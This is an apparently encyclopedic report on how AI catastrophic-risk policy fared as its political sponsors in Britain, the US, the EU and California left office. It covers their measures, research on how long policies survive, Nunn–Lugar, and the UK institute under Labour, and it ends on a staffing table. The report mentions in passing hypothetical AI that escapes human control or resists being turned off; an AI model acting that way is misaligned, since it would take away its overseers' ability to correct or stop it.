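# Turnover among officials who championed AI catastrophic-risk policy, 2023–2026

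## The champions of 2023 and 2024, and how few they were

Heads of government took up advanced artificial intelligence in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Over the following year, a small number of politicians in Britain, the United States and the European Union used their offices to act on such warnings. They convened a summit, founded public bodies to test AI models, signed an executive order, negotiated EU rules and drafted legislation for the US Senate and California.

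Several of these officials left office soon afterwards. Between July 2024 and January 2025, Rishi Sunak lost a general election in Britain, Dragoș Tudorache finished his term in the European Parliament, Mitt Romney retired from the US Senate and Joe Biden handed the presidency to Donald Trump. How much their departures could set back their policies depends partly on how many other people were doing the same work, and in mid-2024 few were.

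### What makes someone a champion

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that advanced AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable harm, through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) similarly warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". American senators tend to write "extreme risks" to mean much the same thing.

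Deliberate harm is misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen. Unintentional harm includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Many politicians who worry about misuse have never endorsed concerns about loss of control, and what they drafted reflects that difference.

A champion is an office-holder who publicly named catastrophic AI risk and used the office to create or sponsor a measure against it. A measure can be a bill, a law, an executive order, a summit agreement or a public body. Most measures have several supporters, so it helps to distinguish the lead sponsor, who is chiefly responsible, from those who co-signed. Most of the measures focus on frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable of their time.

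This definition excludes many people, including politicians who wanted an AI law because of deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs.

### What they built or proposed

Britain produced two measures within a week. Sunak announced the first at the Royal Society on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). It was a state body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), that would test new models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". At the time, only the companies were testing their own models, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, which grew into the institute (Jakub Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025). Sunak also said he would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The institute therefore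 had no act of Parliament establishing it, and depended on a prime minister's decision and the companies' willingness to share their models.

The other British measure was the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to its declaration. They made unenforceable promises to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, to develop their own policies based on it, and to meet again in 2024.

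Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened. Four senators summarised its requirements in a letter the following spring (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidance on evaluating AI-enabled cyber and biological harm, and the Energy Department had to build tools for judging whether a model's outputs could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In November 2023 the administration also launched a US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, as a counterpart to the British one. An executive order binds federal agencies only until a later president cancels it, and Trump cancelled Biden's in January 2025.

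The European Union put its rules in a statute, the AI Act. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable of these, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. According to Kraus, France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for general-purpose models in late 2023 and argued for voluntary self-regulation, some eighteen months after France had proposed bringing such models into the Act.

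Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. According to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*, Tudorache became interested in 2015, when he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how machines smarter than humans might escape human control.

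Two outlines for federal legislation came out of the US Senate. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Judiciary subcommittee that covers technology, announced one of them on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, is about a page long. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" would register with an independent body, which could audit them and would license only developers with proper testing, risk management and incident reporting. The text also covers export controls, liability in court, watermarks for deepfakes and limits on AI for children. It does not mention catastrophe, but Blumenthal had done so at a hearing that July, when he called for an agency that would also research countermeasures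 to "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

Romney's group confined itself to extreme risk. On 16 April 2024 he, the Democrat Jack Reed, the Republican Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King sent their letter to the Senate's AI working group, with a proposed framework attached. It would apply to models above 10²⁶ operations that were either broadly capable or meant for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear development, and it had three stages:

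- Firms selling or renting very large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.
- Developers would notify the overseer before training began, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse, and secure the model against theft.
- Before release, developers would need a licence. A low-risk model could go out as open source, a riskier one only to vetted customers.

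The senators suggested that the overseer could be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee like the one that reviews foreign investment.

This proposal was demanding by American standards, but it covered only half of the definition above. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the framework but objected to this omission. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) asked the senators to add the dangers of autonomous systems that even well-meaning users might fail to control.

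Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It was before the legislature in June 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

That makes eight measures, counting each summit agreement and each institute separately. Only the European rules were a statute. The two Senate outlines were not yet bills. Romney said his proposal was unlikely to pass in 2024 "because we move as slow as molasses", Roll Call reported in *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

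### The champions in June 2024

Nine people meet the definition, six of them as lead sponsors. The evidence for the four senators in Romney's group comes from their own statements in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office.

| Champion | Office | Party | Measure | Evidence of naming extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister, Britain | Conservative | Bletchley summit and UK AISI (lead) | Warned that humanity could "lose control of AI completely" (Sunak) |
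| Joe Biden | US president | Democrat | Executive Order 14110 and US institute (lead) | Signed an order with provisions on mass-casualty weapons and cyber risk (Office of Senator Reed) |
| Dragoș Tudorache | Member of the European Parliament | REPER, in the liberal Renew group | EU rules for the most capable models (lead) | Credits *Superintelligence* with showing him AI's dangers (Romania Insider) |
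| Mitt Romney | US senator, Utah | Republican | Extreme-risk framework (lead) | "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large" (Office of Senator Reed) |
| Jack Reed | US senator, Rhode Island | Democrat | Extreme-risk framework | "key catastrophic challenges posed by AI" (Office of Senator Reed) |
| Jerry Moran | US senator, Kansas | Republican | Extreme-risk framework | "extreme risks that would threaten our national security" (Office of Senator Reed) |
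| Angus King | US senator, Maine | Independent | Extreme-risk framework | "biological, chemical, cyber, and nuclear threats" (Office of Senator Reed) |
| Richard Blumenthal | US senator, Connecticut | Democrat | Licensing framework (lead) | "potentially even human extinction" (Senate Judiciary Committee) |
| Scott Wiener | California state senator | Democrat | SB 1047 (lead) | Wrote a bill directed at mass-casualty "critical harms" |

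The evidence is weaker for some rows than for others. Biden's row is based on a document he signed, not on anything he said aloud, though Romney's group read the document as echoing their own concern over catastrophe. Tudorache's is based on a book he admired. A stricter reader could remove both. Romney is listed as his group's lead because his name came first and the senators asked the public to send comments to a mailbox at his office.

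Hawley is the hardest case to classify. He endorsed a licensing regime that would have covered every frontier developer in the country, and he came close to naming catastrophic risk in May 2023. At a hearing that month, he wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or "more like the atom bomb", according to the transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). But the priorities he listed in July were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his "true nightmare" was two or three corporations controlling AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) describes his own earlier outline as being about corporate guardrails. He wanted tough AI regulation, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk, so the table leaves him out and credits the framework to Blumenthal.

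Two House Democrats from California, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs, also come close. Lieu had signed the extinction statement, and the two worked on a provision in the annual defence bill to keep a human in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The provision constrains the military's use of AI but does not regulate frontier models. On chemical and biological weapons, Lieu told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held months of briefings on AI, but the policy road map he issued in May 2024 and its supporting material mentioned existential risk once.

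Of the nine champions, four were Democrats, two were Republicans, one was an independent, one was a British Conservative and one was a European liberal.

### How concentrated the work was

Roll Call's reporter wrote in June 2024 of "a handful of lawmakers" pressing the issue. A more exact measure is the "effective number" that political scientists use to gauge how many parties matter in a parliament. They square each party's share of the seats, add the squares and divide one by the total. The same formula can be applied to people and the measures they led. The result would be one if a single person had led all eight measures, and eight if each measure had a different leader.

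No published figure of this kind exists, so this count is the report's own. Sunak and Biden each led two of the eight measures, and Tudorache, Romney, Blumenthal and Wiener each led one.

Effective number = 1 ÷ [2 × (1/4)² + 4 × (1/8)²] = 1 ÷ 0.1875 ≈ 5.3

By this figure no one person dominated. The weakness appears when the same measures are sorted by jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction | Measures | Lead sponsors | People under the looser definition |
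|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 | 1 (Sunak) | 2 |
| United States, federal | 4 | 3 (Biden, Romney, Blumenthal) | 10 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 (Tudorache) | 2 |
| California | 1 | 1 (Wiener) | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 15 |

Each measure had one lead sponsor who met the definition, and each jurisdiction outside the US federal government had only one such sponsor in total. Romney could not stand in for Sunak, because an American senator has no say over a British institute. So 5.3 overstates how many champions any one jurisdiction had. The effective number is exactly one for Britain, the European Union and California, and about 2.7 for the US federal government.

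The looser definition in the last column doesn't require someone to have spoken of catastrophe. It includes anyone who shared the lead on a measure, co-sponsored it or ran the department in charge. That adds Benifei, Hawley, Michelle Donelan (Sunak's technology secretary) and Gina Raimondo (Biden's commerce secretary), and gives Reed, Moran and King a share of the credit. It also adds Lieu and Jacobs, whose nuclear clause becomes a ninth measure. People who share a measure split the credit equally. Donelan, for example, gets half the credit for each of the two British measures, and Raimondo gets half for the US institute but none for the executive order. Under this definition, fifteen people qualify and the effective number rises to about 11.2.

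That jump is large but partly illusory, because Donelan held office only as long as Sunak's government did, and Raimondo only as long as Biden's administration, so a single election removes both members of each pair. Excluding the two Senate outlines, on the ground that neither was a bill in June 2024, lowers the strict count to four people and the effective number to 3.6.

### How the issue reached them

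It is not clear why these nine took up the subject when colleagues with the same briefings did not. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, an essay he wrote after the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, that safety advocates got to them first. In his account, politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and badly wanted someone to explain it. The people best able to do so were often experts who also worried about catastrophe, and they passed on that worry as they explained the technology. Leicht's main example is Sunak. He says Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates led to both UK AISI and the Bletchley summit.

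Leicht offers this as an insider's reading and does not test it, but Blumenthal's hearings fit it fairly well. In May 2023, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among the witnesses, Blumenthal said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the displacement of millions of workers. Ten weeks later he heard from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all submitted testimony on severe risks. This time he opened with extinction, engineered viruses and machines that resist being turned off, and told the witnesses that their testimony had reinforced the public's fears. According to his office's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, he asked later in the hearing about a "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus on its own. The extinction statement had appeared between the two hearings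 and may also have influenced him.

Hawley sat beside Blumenthal through both hearings and came away talking about monopoly, so contact with experts was evidently not enough to make a senator champion catastrophic risk. Tudorache's interest began with a book, years before ChatGPT. Romney's group relied heavily on the national-security establishment. Their letter cites the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and a director at Argonne National Laboratory, alongside academic and nonprofit studies of bioweapons. This is compatible with Leicht's account, since he thinks advocates in 2023 could pitch national security to conservatives and the power of big technology companies to liberals. But it suggests that senators came to the subject in more than one way, and that at least one was through institutions that outlast any single politician.

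If Leicht is right about Sunak, champions are hard to replace. Officials who took office in 2025 had usually formed a view of AI already, and an adviser could tell them within minutes which side an expert had taken in the fight over SB 1047. Leicht also points out that neither American party had made AI safety part of its platform. The Democrats did not campaign on Biden's record on AI, and Leicht thinks they did little to defend it after Biden left office. Politicians who inherit a party commitment have some reason to keep it even if they don't care about the subject, but the champions mostly left no such commitment to their successors.

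Some people objected to their influence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argues that existential risk became a central concern in 2023 and often drew attention away from the harms that corporate AI was already causing. As evidence of the tension between these concerns, it cites a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave in London on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. She called existential threats profound, then described threats "currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential", such as discriminatory AI systems. Critics had made a similar complaint about Sunak's Royal Society speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

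This seems a fair description of London. Sunak named disinformation, fraud and child abuse in passing, gave much more time to weapons and loss of control, and declined to legislate on any of it. It is much less convincing about Washington. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline is mostly about present harms, Schumer's road map barely addressed extreme risk, and Romney's group wrote that their framework was meant to add to proposals on other risks, "not at the exclusion of" them. AI Now itself calls Biden's order a bright spot. There were nine champions across four jurisdictions, and it is hard to see how they could have crowded out much in a legislature of 535 people.

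Most of what governments did in the name of safety was voluntary, and the testing institutes worked closely with the companies whose models they examined. AI Now's second criticism is that this let the industry lead its own regulation. Voluntary arrangements are also vulnerable to turnover, because they do not legally bind the next minister, who can let them lapse without asking parliament.

### The case against calling the group thin

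A count of lead sponsors can mislead because it leaves out most of the people who stayed in office. Reed, Moran, King, Blumenthal and Hawley all remained in the Senate after Romney left, and Benifei remained in the European Parliament after Tudorache left. Romney's group also gained a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, when its members turned their framework into a bill at the end of 2024. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a bill that would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Counting her, seven sitting legislators in two jurisdictions had put their names to a measure or negotiated one, which would be a respectable number on most subjects.

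Most of the people who did the work were civil servants. Sunak hired people to test models, and an election does not remove them from their jobs. The US institute was part of a department with permanent staff, and the Commission became legally responsible for the European rules, regardless of who sat in Parliament.

These are good points, and they matter more for some measures than for others. An institute can keep testing models without a champion, at least while its budget lasts. A Senate outline has no effect unless a senator is willing to spend time on it, and signing a colleague's letter is weak evidence of that willingness. Before Romney left, none of the seven had been the lead sponsor of a measure devoted to extreme risk. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline was much broader, and so was the Act that Benifei negotiated. Civil servants cannot introduce bills, and they rarely get to tell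 the public why their work matters. Whether the seven were really a reserve depends on what they did after the leads left.

### The inheritance test

A successor is the person who took over the office or, in the case of a legislator's bill, whoever took over the subject. For each one there are three questions to ask:

1. Did the body or law survive?
2. Did the successor name the risk?
3. Did the successor advance a measure?

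An institute counts as surviving if its staff still test frontier models for dangerous abilities, even if its name has changed. Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For a bill that never passed, survival means that someone introduced it again.

As in the table, an official names the risk by making a public statement or signing a text about mass harm from weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A general statement that AI brings risks as well as opportunities does not count. Advancing a measure means creating a new bill, body, power or agreement, or substantially strengthening an existing one. Renewing an institute's budget is counted under survival.

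The answers can easily differ. Civil servants may keep an institute running for years under ministers who never mention its purpose, in which case the first answer is yes and the other two are no. A successor may give good speeches about extinction without changing the law.

A yes to the third question also needs a date. If a successor acted soon after taking office, by building on work already under way, inheritance is a reasonable explanation. If the successor did nothing for eighteen months and then acted in the weeks after a serious AI incident, the incident probably explains more than the predecessor does.

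## What research finds when a policy loses its sponsor

Political scientists have written far more about how laws pass than about what happens to them afterwards, and little of their work follows a measure after its sponsor leaves. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from theories of what sponsors do and from counts of how long programmes, laws and ministers last.

### What a sponsor contributes

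The usual starting point is John Kingdon, an American political scientist who tried in the 1980s to explain why Washington takes up some problems and ignores others. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes his definition of the agenda as the set of subjects to which officials are paying "some serious attention at any given time". Kingdon thought that problems, proposed solutions and political opportunities develop more or less separately, and that policy changes when somebody connects them during the short time when all three are available.

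Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may work inside or outside government, and their distinguishing trait is a "willingness to invest their resources – time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money", a phrase quoted in i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs*. Cairney (2017) combines many case studies into a single account of the role, in which entrepreneurs have to frame a problem, have a solution ready, and notice when policymakers have a reason to choose it.

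The champions of 2023 and 2024 were policy entrepreneurs who also held office. The advocates who briefed Sunak were policy entrepreneurs too, and they kept their jobs when he lost his. A departure may therefore do less damage than it first seems to, because the ideas and the people who developed them usually remain. But advisers can't call a hearing or set a summit's agenda. Those powers pass to the official's successor, who has different priorities.

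Staff often leave too. A US senator's aides and a British minister's political advisers lose their posts when the politician leaves, and those who understood the subject may not find a job in another office. Relationships take longer to rebuild. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that new ministers have to learn their brief and get to know new people before they can achieve much.

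A sponsor's willingness to spend political capital is probably the hardest thing to replace. A rule against catastrophic risk benefits everyone slightly, while a few companies bear its cost, so a politician who pushes for it makes some determined enemies and wins few votes. A successor who merely agrees with the policy has little reason to push for it.

Kingdon's framework explains change better than stability, a weakness that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that policy on a subject can stay the same for decades because a stable "policy monopoly" controls how people define the issue and who takes part in decisions about it. Change comes when the monopoly breaks down. A policy protected this way hardly needs a sponsor, but the protection takes years to build, and the AI measures were between a few months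 and a year old when their sponsors began to leave.

A policy can also gain a new sponsor later. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, describe policy entrepreneurs as pivotal figures who emerge in turbulent times. If they are right, a serious incident could give a neglected policy a new champion with no ties to the old one.

### How long programmes and laws last

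Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published the best-known study of programme survival in 2010. They followed all 2,059 US federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and recorded which ones Congress cut, altered or abolished. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that such changes were remarkably common, and more frequent when control of Congress switched parties. Abolitions spiked in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

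Summarising the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, about 34 to 40 per cent of programmes would change substantially or disappear within that decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰ to 1 − 0.95¹⁰). Most federal programmes hand out money, and the recipients lobby to keep it. A body that tests AI models has no closely comparable group to lobby for it, so its odds may be worse.

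An agency's risk of closure may rise before it falls. *Political learning from rare events* formally models when politicians close agencies, a step that is costly and hard to reverse. In the model, they do so only after learning how an agency performs, so it is fairly safe at first, more at risk once politicians have formed a view of it, and safer again if it survives that. This contradicts the old rule that the risk simply falls with age. It also means that an institute's survival through a new government's first year is weak evidence that the government values it.

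Laws differ from programmes because Congress can rewrite a law while leaving it in force. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant US laws Congress amends soon after passing them. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. This conflicts with the common belief that a broad coalition protects a law. A possible explanation is that a unified majority can write what it wants and entrench it, while a divided one leaves more for later Congresses to reopen.

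In a follow-up project, Maltzman and Shipan found that laws also last longer when they are simpler and less divisive. A sponsor would therefore do best with a simple law that a united majority passes and few people strongly oppose, though such a law is hard to achieve. Amendment is an ambiguous outcome because it can strengthen or weaken a law.

Major laws are hard to repeal outright. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) collected major repeals by Congress over more than 130 years and found that they cluster when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. In Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa gives some reasons why major repeals are rare. A repeal hurts identifiable people who benefit from the law, while its gains are spread so widely that hardly anyone notices them. The party that passed the law will also defend it as part of its brand.

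Neither protection applies very well to AI safety. The few companies that have to obey a rule on frontier models are the ones that would gain from its repeal, and Leicht argued that neither of the two American parties had adopted AI safety as its own issue.

Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, provides a simple way to think about a successor's choice. One party passes a law that benefits it by B and costs its rival C. It can include concessions worth T to the rival, which reduce the rival's loss to C − T. Now suppose the rival wins power, and that repeal would cost it k in time, votes and goodwill. It repeals the law only if

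C − T > k

Concessions reduce the left side, and separated powers increase the right side because a repeal needs the same consent as a new law. In Britain, k is low when the government has a secure majority. In Washington it is usually high, though an executive order has almost none of this protection against repeal.

The inequality also suggests that a successor's party should matter more than their personality. A successor from the same party shares in B and has nothing to gain from repeal, even when repeal is easy. But the model covers only repeal, and a successor who likes a policy can still neglect it.

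### Ministers who move on

The Institute for Government has documented for more than a decade how quickly British ministers change jobs. Its 2011 study found that most spent just over two years in a post (summarised in WiredGov, *Frequent reshuffles 'damage the quality of government'*, 2011). By early 2018, 85 of the government's 122 ministers had taken up their posts since the 2017 election (WiredGov, *Whitehall Monitor 2018*, 2018). The Institute's *Government reshuffles* (2020) reports that secretaries of state spend almost a year less in the job than their German equivalents, and that there had been 18 housing ministers since 1997.

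Further education, meaning colleges and vocational training, fared worse. Public Finance's *IfG counts cost of government policy changes* (2017) reports the institute's count of 28 major pieces of legislation and 48 secretaries of state over the previous thirty years. Students and employers could not be sure that a qualification would still exist in a few years. Successors kept legislating on the subject, and each new scheme displaced an older one before anybody could tell whether it worked. A successor who advances a measure may therefore be undoing the predecessor's work.

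These reports establish that turnover is high and that many ministers and officials consider it harmful, but they are less convincing about how much harm it does. The institute chose to study further education because policy there had been so unstable, and it had no similar field with long-serving ministers for comparison. Frequent changes of minister may also be a symptom of low priority, since prime ministers are more likely to shuffle the jobs they care least about.

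Permanent officials are supposed to provide continuity, but they move too. Johnstone (2019), in *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*, reports the institute's estimate that excessive turnover in the civil service costs up to £74 million a year and weakens institutional memory. One in four staff left the Cabinet Office in 2017–18. If experts leave a young institute at a similar rate, it can lose most of what made it useful even if a minister keeps it open.

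### Nunn–Lugar after Nunn, and after Lugar

The Nunn–Lugar programme is a useful precedent because it dealt with a catastrophic risk, began with two identifiable sponsors and lost them sixteen years apart. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed spending American defence money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. An earlier plan for Soviet aid that Nunn drew up with a leading House Democrat had just failed for lack of support. The new version passed the Senate 86 to 8 and let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget.

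Nunn retired in January 1997. By then the Nunn-Lugar programme had survived a change of president and a Republican takeover of Congress, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the nuclear warheads they inherited. The programme had a legal basis, an office in the Defense Department and a place in the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Lugar, its other sponsor, was still in the Senate. In 2002 new projects stalled because the Bush administration would not certify that Russia met the law's arms-control conditions. Lugar pressed for a power to waive the conditions, and Congress granted one, a clear example of a remaining sponsor doing something that a Pentagon office could not do for itself.

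Nunn also kept working on the subject after he left office. In 2001 he co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on the same dangers, and so remained a policy entrepreneur.

Lugar lost his party's primary in May 2012 and left the Senate the following January. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement that let the Americans work there. A narrower arrangement replaced it in June 2013 and excluded American help in dismantling missiles or chemical weapons. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea. The programme continued elsewhere. It helped destroy Syria's chemical weapons in 2014, and Congress consolidated the programme's legal authorities in a new statute that December.

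The Russian work collapsed because of a decision Russia made while Lugar was still a senator. Russia was richer than in 1991 and no longer wanted to look like a recipient of aid. The dates alone could mislead someone into blaming Lugar's election defeat. If he had been re-elected, he might have argued for a better replacement, but he could not have made Moscow sign it. People remember Nunn–Lugar because it lasted, so it is better evidence of how a programme can outlive a sponsor than of how often that happens.

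### Three expectations to check

These findings suggest what should have happened to the AI measures if they behaved like other policies.

| Expectation | Where to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes outlast executive orders | The EU's AI Act and Biden's order | Legislators quickly repeal the Act's rules for the most capable models, or a hostile president keeps the order |
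| Unpassed bills lapse and need a new sponsor | The bill from Romney's group | The remaining co-sponsors promptly reintroduce it without a new leader |
| A change of party does more damage than a change of person | Elections in Britain and the United States, against reshuffles within a governing party | A rival party builds on the policy, or a same-party successor drops it |

There is unusually good evidence that statutes last. *How long do policy changes matter* examines more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. A proposal that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 per cent, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of passage itself. Passing a proposal raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Most proposals that narrowly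 failed were therefore not simply adopted a few years later, and just missing passage can greatly reduce a bill's long-term chance of becoming law. The comparison between the AI Act and Biden's order is much rougher, because the two come from different governments as well as having different legal forms.

Any bill that Congress has not passed dies when its two-year term ends and has to be introduced again, so part of the expectation about bills is true by rule. Researchers can check how long reintroduction takes, who does it and how much of the original text remains.

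### Separating a departure from everything else

The difficulty with all of this is that the champions did not leave while everything else stood still. Models became more capable, AI companies grew richer and more politically active, and some governments changed party in the same months. As a rough sum:

change in policy = effect of the person + effect of the party + effect of events + effect of the technology

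After an election defeat all four terms can move together, and the total says little about any one of them.

Reshuffles help separate the effect of losing a minister from the effect of a change in the governing party, because only the minister changes. If policy weakens after an election defeat but not after a reshuffle at about the same time, the change of party is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because prime ministers choose when to move ministers. A prime minister who has already lost interest in a policy may remove the minister who championed it, in which case the departure is a result of the policy change rather than its cause.

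When a new party takes charge of an existing institution, the institution's staff, powers and purpose stay roughly constant, which allows a different check. If it keeps testing models under ministers who did not create it, it evidently did not need its founder to survive. Its survival does not show whether it would have grown faster under the founder.

Sponsors who stayed in office, such as Blumenthal and Hawley, are also a useful comparison. If their licensing framework failed to advance too, Romney's retirement is a poor explanation for the fate of his group's bill, and the Senate's general reluctance to regulate AI is a better one.

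The dates needed for the inheritance test are more useful when compared across governments. If governments act within weeks of the same incident whether or not they kept their champions, the incident is probably responsible. If only the governments with a champion act, the person mattered. Because there are only six lead sponsors, not all of whom have left, these comparisons can rule out some bad explanations but can't reliably estimate one politician's effect.

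## Rishi Sunak's defeat and what Labour kept

Sunak was the first of the six lead sponsors to lose office. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 by a landslide, and Keir Starmer became prime minister the next day. He took over a testing institute that had money, staff and working agreements with the AI companies, but not the statutory basis that Labour had promised to give it.

### From a briefing to an institute

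Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley and arrived in Downing Street in 2022, did a lot to get Sunak interested in AI. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, describes how de Zoete told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand what their own models were doing. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government, and in early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's own voice.

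That May, Altman returned to Downing Street with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by turning the conversation from economic opportunity to risk. He also got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release, which no other government had managed.

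Nobody had yet worked out what this access would involve. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. A tester could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can design experiments on one can probably design them on the other. Officials came away believing they had to stay on good terms with the companies.

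The testers belonged to a taskforce announced by the government in April 2023. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual survey of AI research, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compares his authority to that of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines and could make decisions quickly.

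Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, made the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the Bletchley summit. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), she explained that the institute would inform policy but not regulate. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), adds that it would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies could release them. In the paper, the government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. TIME put the institute's budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart.

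Sunak wanted an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to a shared scientific report. The government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing and housed his secretariat in the institute.

All this depended heavily on Sunak's own enthusiasm. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said that Sunak "saw AI as a way to build a legacy in a short time" and cared personally about the issue, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. But a former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that all the talk of safety was putting people off AI.

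### Who left in July 2024

The election removed the ministers and left most of the institute's leadership in place.

| Person | Role under Sunak | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | Lost office but kept his seat in the Commons |
| Michelle Donelan | Technology secretary | Lost both her office and her seat |
| Viscount Camrose | AI minister | Lost office but stayed in the House of Lords |
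| Henry de Zoete | Prime minister's AI adviser | Left in July 2024, and later returned as the institute's director |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser who helped prepare Bletchley | Advised Starmer, then joined Anthropic |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the institute | Stayed |
| Nate Burnikell | Official at the institute since it began | Stayed, and is now its chief strategy officer |

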